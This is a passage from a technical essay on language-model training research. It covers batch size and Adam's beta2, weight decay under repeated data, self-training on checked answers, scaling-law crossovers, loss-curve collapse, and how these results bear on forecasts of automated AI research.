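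Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, traced the small-batch half of the U to Adam's β₂ setting, which Xiao had not changed. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and β₂ is the fraction of the old average that it retains at each step. Xiao used β₂ = 0.95, which halves the influence of a past gradient after about 13.5 steps. Those steps cover about 1.8 million tokens with 256 sequences per batch but only about 110,000 with 16, so Adam's average draws on one-sixteenth as much text.

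To keep this half-life constant in tokens, β₂ has to change with the batch size. For a change from B to B*, the rule is

β₂* = β₂^(B*/B)

Rescaling β₂ for a batch of 16 sequences instead of 256 raises it from 0.95 to about 0.997. Marek's team reran Xiao's experiment with the 19-million-parameter model. With β₂ fixed, they reproduced his finding that batches of 16 and 32 did worse than batches of 128 and 256. With β₂ rescaled and no further tuning, the small batches did as well as the larger ones. They did not rerun the 151-million-parameter experiment, but Xiao kept β₂ fixed there too.

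In their own sweep, with a 30-million-parameter model and batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, every optimizer did best at the smallest batch size. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with Adam on one sequence at a time also beat a standard run with batches of 512 sequences. This comparison somewhat favors small batches, because the standard run used published settings that the team lacked the resources to tune. When they tuned the learning rates for a 124-million-parameter model, the two batch sizes performed about equally well.

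So Xiao was wrong about small batches, at least for the model that Marek and colleagues retested. Marek's team attribute the advantage of small batches to optimization, however, so the result doesn't revive the old argument for them. For a given number of tokens, a large batch allows fewer steps, so each step must be longer and relies on predicting the loss further from the current weights. Processors work inefficiently on very small batches, which limits how small a batch can usefully be. On a large cluster, the smallest efficient batch can contain many millions of tokens.

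### When the text runs out

Xiao names two situations where his argument could fail. In post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions or solve problems, there are often fewer tokens than parameters. Pretraining could also return to one of the older regimes if compute keeps growing while the supply of good text does not. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold per year while web text grows by 3 percent.

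Kim's team simulated such a shortage by training on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, overfitting returned. A 300-million-parameter model improved over the first several passes over the data and then got worse. Even when they tuned the number of passes for each model size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one.

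They then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a 150-million-parameter model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times standard practice. With these settings every increase in size helped, and the loss followed

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. Doubling the model roughly halves the distance to 3.43, the predicted limit for an infinitely large model. The best loss without the extra regularization was about 3.75. The largest model had seven parameters for every distinct token, well inside the second-descent regime, and the smooth curve agrees with theory for that regime. In regression models, optimal regularization removes the peaks in test error that Xiao and colleagues analyzed in 2022.

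Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped even more. Kim and colleagues estimate that combining many large models could lower the loss to a limit of 3.17, which the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach. This figure relies on several extrapolations in a row. Five 1.4-billion-parameter models that they actually trained did as well together as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much data. However, extra weight decay did not help when the team continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, although repeating the data and averaging models did.

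Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the cost of repetition directly. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. An earlier scaling law by Muennighoff and colleagues let repeated text lose its value gradually, but could not represent a loss that rises with further passes. Lovelace's team added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law instead:

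L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of extra passes after the first. The third term counts repeated text as new text, while the last term adds a penalty for each repetition, which is larger when the model is large relative to the data. With a single pass, R = 0 and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. On the runs with repeated data, this version explained 95 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 58 percent for the earlier law. A version with three more constants fit even better, and in that version each extra pass does more harm than the one before.

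Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70 percent, from 0.023 to 0.007. The table gives the losses that the fitted formulas imply for a 250-million-parameter model with 100 million distinct tokens.

| Passes | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 3.71 | 3.61 |
| 8 | 3.68 | 3.45 |
| 16 | 3.94 | 3.42 |

Going from 8 passes to 16 makes the model worse with standard weight decay but still helps slightly with strong weight decay. When fresh text is plentiful, however, standard weight decay works better. For the same model and a single pass over 5 billion tokens, the formulas give a loss of 2.85 with standard weight decay and 2.99 with strong. Lovelace and colleagues compared the best single-pass models and found that strong weight decay did worse at every compute budget.

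This is the controlled comparison that Xiao's image and language experiments could not provide. With the same architecture, optimizer and kind of text, strong regularization hurts when the data are fresh and helps when they are repeated many times. His account of the regimes therefore holds up well, but "scaling-centric" advice applies only while new text is available.

The formula also changes how to spend compute on a fixed dataset. Beyond some budget, it recommends a larger model and fewer passes. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, it called for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while the Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as new, called for 700 million parameters and ten. Lovelace's team trained both. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.73 and the smaller one 20.44. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.)

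The best weight decay found in such studies is hard to carry over to other training runs. Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0002, whereas Kim and colleagues used tuned rates of 0.001 to 0.003. Because AdamW multiplies the decay coefficient by the learning rate, the same coefficient shrinks the weights 5 to 15 times faster at the higher rates. Lovelace and colleagues also caution that their fitted exponents may not hold for the largest models in use.

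### Training on checkable answers

Xiao had seen overfitting in post-training before he wrote the essay. He was one of 41 co-authors on *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), though he only gave feedback. The team wanted to improve Google's PaLM 2 models at mathematics and programming without more human-written solutions.

In their method, the model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem in the training set and 64 to each programming problem. A program then checks the final answer or runs the code on test cases, and discards every solution that fails. The team fine-tunes the model on the correct solutions, keeping at most ten per problem so that easy problems don't dominate. The improved model writes the solutions for the next round.

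On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger PaLM 2 model gained 6.3 percentage points and the smaller one 5.9. On the introductory problems of APPS, a programming benchmark, the gains were 6.4 and 5.6 points. The model's own solutions were also better training material than human ones, even when the team used the same 5,000 or so questions for both, with one solution per question. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own output.

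Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round of the loop, but accuracy on new problems did not. In mathematics, most of the gain came in the first round, and the larger model reached 41 percent after the second and 41.9 percent after the third. In programming, the second round made the models worse on new problems. The team suspected overfitting, since APPS supplied only 2,342 training problems and MATH 7,500. The loop can generate any number of new solutions, but only to these same problems.

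One of their precautions was to restart from the original pretrained model in every round instead of continuing from the latest version. This made little difference on APPS but gave much better results on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training data.

Singh and colleagues chose separate rounds because reinforcement learning that continuously updates a large model on its newest attempts required a lot of computation. Developers have since used the continuous approach on problems with checkable answers, as DeepSeek did with R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025.

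## Methods that win at small scale and lose at large scale, 2024 to 2026

In the second half of *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, Xiao reports that small pretraining experiments can mislead developers about which method will work best at large scale, even when fresh text is plentiful. A researcher working on image classifiers could test an idea on CIFAR-10 and then retune the settings on ImageNet. Retuning a 100-billion-parameter language model costs far too much, so developers choose its settings and methods from experiments on smaller models. But one method can give the lower loss below a certain scale and another above it, which Xiao calls a scaling-law crossover.

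### Three crossovers

The first case looked like a stability problem. Xiao trained six-layer Transformers of thirteen widths, from 128 to 6,144, for 200,000 steps each at a learning rate of 2/1,024. The loss fell smoothly with compute until about 100 exaflops (an exaflop here is 10^18 arithmetic operations), then jumped above the trend at width 3,072. That model's loss had spiked early in training and then recovered. Adding QK-norm removed the spike and put the large models back on a smooth curve, which seemed to solve the problem.

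The underlying problem was the learning rate. Xiao compared the constant rate with a rate of 2/width, which his work with Everett had suggested. Up to width 1,024, the two rules gave nearly the same loss, with the constant rate perhaps slightly ahead. Beyond that, 2/width did better by a growing margin, with or without QK-norm. At width 6,144, the constant rate was six times the rate given by the 2/width rule. QK-norm had stopped the high rate from causing visible instability, but the models were still learning less than they could.

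The second case compares two recipes that set weight decay differently, in models trained with 20 tokens per parameter. One used muP with a weight decay of 0.000566 at every width, since muP's developers advise against changing it with width. The other used a learning rate of 2/width and a weight decay of 0.1 × 2/width, or about 0.0001 at width 2,048. The muP recipe did better in small models and worse in large ones.

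Xiao suggests that this is probably because muP assumes a fixed number of training steps. If the number of layers stays the same, doubling the width quadruples the parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the training text also quadruples, and so does the number of steps if the batch size stays the same. A constant decay then shrinks the weights over four times as many steps. Xiao found that constant decay kept the weights much smaller throughout training. However, the two recipes differ in more than weight decay, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

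Xiao could not explain the third crossover. He scaled width and depth together and compared a baseline with a package that combined a gated activation function, wider feed-forward layers, four times the weight decay, and gradient normalization, which divides the gradient by its typical size before passing it to AdamW. In small models the package lowered the loss and made it less sensitive to the learning rate, but its advantage disappeared at 200 to 300 exaflops. Gradient normalization may be harmful in large models, or the package may need its own formula for the learning rate. Xiao also questions why a fix that worked up to 1,000 exaflops should be expected to work at 10,000.

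### Predicting where two curves cross

Developers could avoid expensive tests if small runs told them where two methods will cross. Xiao tried this with the baseline and the gradient-normalization package. For each he fitted the curve

L(f) = af^b + c

to five models trained with up to 40 exaflops. Here f is compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The fitted curves crossed between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops, at 13 to 25 times the true scale. The package departed from its predicted curve at about 300 exaflops and the baseline at about 1,000.

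Large errors of this kind are easy to make because competing methods often have nearly parallel loss curves. Suppose two methods have losses of 4f^(−0.10) and 5f^(−0.13). The losses are equal when f^0.03 = 5/4, which gives f = 1.25^(1/0.03), or about 1,700. If the second exponent is really −0.125, the crossing moves to 1.25^(1/0.025), or about 7,500. That is more than four times as large, yet in a small run at f = 40 the change raises the second method's loss by less than 2 percent.

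Predicting the loss of a single method is easier than predicting which of two methods will win, because a small error does not reverse any conclusion. Xiao cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which describes accurate predictions from runs with 1,000 and 10,000 times less compute, though he notes that it is unclear what conditions this accuracy requires.

### Why the essay expects more crossovers

A scaling rule sets a model's width, depth, training data, batch size, learning rate and weight decay for each compute budget. Once five of these are chosen, the budget determines the sixth. An optimal rule would give the lowest possible loss at every budget, so no other rule's loss curve could pass below its own. Xiao sees little hope of finding such a rule in practice, and he argues that another rule's curve can probably cross that of any suboptimal rule.

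Developers tune their scaling rules on small models, so the rules they keep tend to do well there, and the faults show up at larger scales. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that training data grow as f^0.27, where f is compute, while the Chinchilla rule uses f^0.5. For a 10,000-fold increase in compute, Kaplan's rule calls for 12 times as much data and the Chinchilla rule for 100 times as much. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculate that the two rules are about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverge above it. The Chinchilla rule may also have faults, since Xiao's work with Paquette showed that the best split of compute between model size and training data depends on the data.

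Developers therefore need a way to compare two methods at a scale where they can do only one run. Xiao thinks transferring hyperparameters with muP is not enough, because it does not help developers choose between optimizers, architectures or datasets, and it mostly covers changes in width alone. Testing only on small models also risks discarding ideas that need scale, such as the vision transformer, an image model that excels mainly when it is large. He advises testing at progressively larger scales until a crossover appears or the team is confident enough to bet on the method. Each test can take days or weeks on more than 100 GPUs.

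### Comparing whole training curves

Xiao later helped develop a more sensitive test. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, compared entire loss curves instead of final losses. Shikai Qiu, then partly an intern at Google DeepMind, ran most of the experiments, and Xiao was the first to notice the effect. For a model with p parameters and a compute-optimal training length of t*, they defined the normalized loss

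ℓ(x) = (L(xt*) − L₀) / (L(t*) − L₀)

where x is the fraction of training completed and L₀ is the estimated loss that remains at any scale. Every normalized curve ends at 1. In a well-scaled family of models, the curves for all sizes nearly coincide, which the team calls collapse.

Power laws explain why. Suppose that the loss after t tokens follows the Chinchilla law, written in suitable units as

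L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

With compute fixed, the loss is lowest when μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν). At the end of compute-optimal training the data term is therefore always r = ν/μ times the size term. Substituting this into the definition of ℓ cancels the model size:

ℓ(x) = (rx^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

For example, if μ and ν are both 0.3, every model's removable loss halfway through training is 12 percent above its final value. This derivation applies to a constant learning rate. When the learning rate decays, the curves match each other even more closely, and late in training the differences between model sizes are smaller than those between runs with different random seeds. A run whose loss is slightly high by chance late in training usually ends slightly high too, so dividing by its own final loss cancels much of the random variation.

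Collapse, in which the normalized loss curves of models of different sizes coincide, can expose the kind of fault behind Xiao's first crossover. When the team replaced muP with a constant learning rate in seven-layer fully connected networks, the smaller networks had almost the same final losses under both rules, but their normalized curves no longer coincided. In Transformers trained on chess games, increasing the data too fast as the models grew barely worsened the final losses but clearly disrupted the collapse.

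A perfect collapse doesn't prove that a recipe is the best one. Training every model for twice its optimal length would also produce a collapse under the power law above, and the normalization removes the final loss, which is needed to rank two methods. The Transformers were also small, with about 10 to 80 million parameters, and were trained on chess records and generated images rather than ordinary text.

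Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, ran the larger test that Qiu's team had called for. They cite Xiao's essay on the lack of direct experiments at the largest scales. They trained language models with about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters, scaling width, depth, batch size, learning rate and weight decay together. The curves collapsed when the models had the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter and the same value of

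τ = B/(ηλD)

Here B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay coefficient and D the number of training tokens. AdamW's weights behave like a moving average of past updates, and τ is roughly the fraction of training that this average covers. The best τ depends on the number of tokens per parameter but not on model size.

This result suggests that even the better recipe in Xiao's second crossover was not optimal. With 20 tokens per parameter and a fixed batch size, D grows as the square of the width, so keeping τ constant requires ηλ to fall as 1/width², but Xiao's recipe lowered ηλ only as 1/width.

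Bergsma's team also used collapse to monitor a 1.8-billion-parameter run. The loss rose visibly only after 90 percent of training, but comparison with a 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had started near 60 percent, when the job restarted on different hardware allocations. The cause was a numerical error in the code that computed the loss. In another experiment, the team chose the weight decay for a 1.7-billion-parameter model after 30 percent of training and for a 3.3-billion-parameter model after 10 percent. They matched each partial curve to a predicted shape to estimate its final loss, and this worked almost as well as finishing every run. Picking the value with the lowest loss so far failed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

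A team with only one full run can thus check whether that run is on course and use partial runs to choose some of its settings. Choosing between optimizers is harder because their curves can have different shapes.

### How much is poor tuning?

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate decays. Developers of many of the alternatives had claimed that their optimizers trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW, but they had often used a badly tuned baseline. Changing only the learning rate in one widely used AdamW recipe doubled the training speed of a 100-million-parameter model.

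After careful tuning, the best alternatives to AdamW were up to 1.4 times as fast in the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but the team did not train models that large, and Xiao's failed prediction is a reason to doubt such fits. The amount of data also changed the ranking. Muon did best with one to four times the Chinchilla amount, but two other matrix-based optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times.

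Poor tuning harms small models more than large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random combinations of settings on models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. With 4 combinations per model size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one. A law emerged with 64, but the team needed 256 to estimate it accurately.

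Good combinations of settings are rarer in small models. About 8 percent came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations therefore has a 28 percent chance of getting that close in the smaller model and a 73 percent chance in the larger one. This makes small models look worse than they are, which distorts any curve fitted to both sizes. Tuning the small models thoroughly is feasible, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

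Even with this much tuning, long extrapolations remained unreliable. Lourie's team fitted separate laws to independent sets of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The laws agreed near the data but gave very different values for the loss that remains at any scale, which eventually dominates the prediction. The team also compared Transformers with normalization layers before each sublayer (pre-norm) and after it (post-norm), and pre-norm did better at the sizes tested. If each design has its own remaining loss, the fitted curves predict that post-norm eventually wins, but if both share the same value, pre-norm stays ahead. The team could not tell from the data which assumption is right. They chose pre-norm because it scaled better over the tested sizes and was easier to tune.

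A predicted crossover may also be hard to confirm. The scaling laws in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) imply that, after enough second-stage training, a base model with less initial training will overtake one with more. The experiments were too noisy to show whether the laws hold beyond that point.

Better tuning would probably remove some crossovers, including the first two in Xiao's essay, which he attributes to bad scaling rules. But it does not let researchers predict how methods will rank at much larger scales. All three of Xiao's crossovers occurred at or below about 300 exaflops, roughly one-fortieth of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues use to represent notable models in 2023. They therefore don't show how common crossovers are at the largest scales.

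### What this means for forecasts

Xiao's essay does not discuss forecasts of AI progress, so any connection to them is an inference from his results. The failed extrapolation is mainly a reason for caution about ranking methods by their small-scale results. A forecaster can still predict the loss of one stable training recipe without knowing which of two new methods will perform better at large scale.

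Neither prediction covers what a model will be able to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that performance on a task can rise, fall or follow no clear trend as models grow. By their count, as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled predictably. Loss is still useful for comparing models trained on the same data, because those with equal loss tend to have similar abilities, even when nobody can predict those abilities. But a small improvement in loss may make no practical difference. In Wen's study, Muon's loss advantage at 1.2 billion parameters did not improve the average benchmark score. Post-training can also add abilities that pretraining loss does not capture.

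The gain from a better algorithm can depend on the amount of compute, though forecasts often treat the two as separate sources of progress. An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. When Gundlach and colleagues tested many of that period's innovations on small models, they found a combined gain of less than a factor of 10. The difference may come from innovations that help more as compute grows. For example, the older LSTM design needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

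Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it comes from two changes, the move from LSTMs to Transformers and the move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's. These are not necessarily crossovers, since a method can be better at every scale and its advantage can still grow with scale. Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the estimate depends on the same kind of long extrapolation that failed for Xiao. If the estimate is roughly right, a shortage of compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers could not fully use the best ideas or recognize them in small tests.

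The same issue affects how much AI systems could speed up AI research without additional hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well research labor can substitute for compute. In its baseline model the two are good substitutes, so many automated researchers could make up for limited compute. In a second model, which accounts for the rising cost of frontier experiments, substitutability is about zero, so adding researchers would achieve little without more compute. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to show which model is right.

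Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think automated research could plausibly overcome such limits. They cite estimates that, after full automation, research labor would grow fast enough to outweigh the fact that new ideas get harder to find. If no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They call the evidence on compute mixed, since small experiments may reveal little about frontier models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and may get better at it.

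Xiao's crossovers support the view that compute is a bottleneck, because the methods that did best in small experiments were the wrong ones for large scale. The work on collapse and careful tuning supports the opposite view. Automated researchers could run the hundreds of small, well-tuned experiments that people usually skip, and reserve large runs for the methods that pass. Whether that would be enough depends on how often rankings still reverse at the frontier, and AI companies hold most of the relevant data. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring these companies to report how much compute and experiments limit their progress, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and automated researchers.
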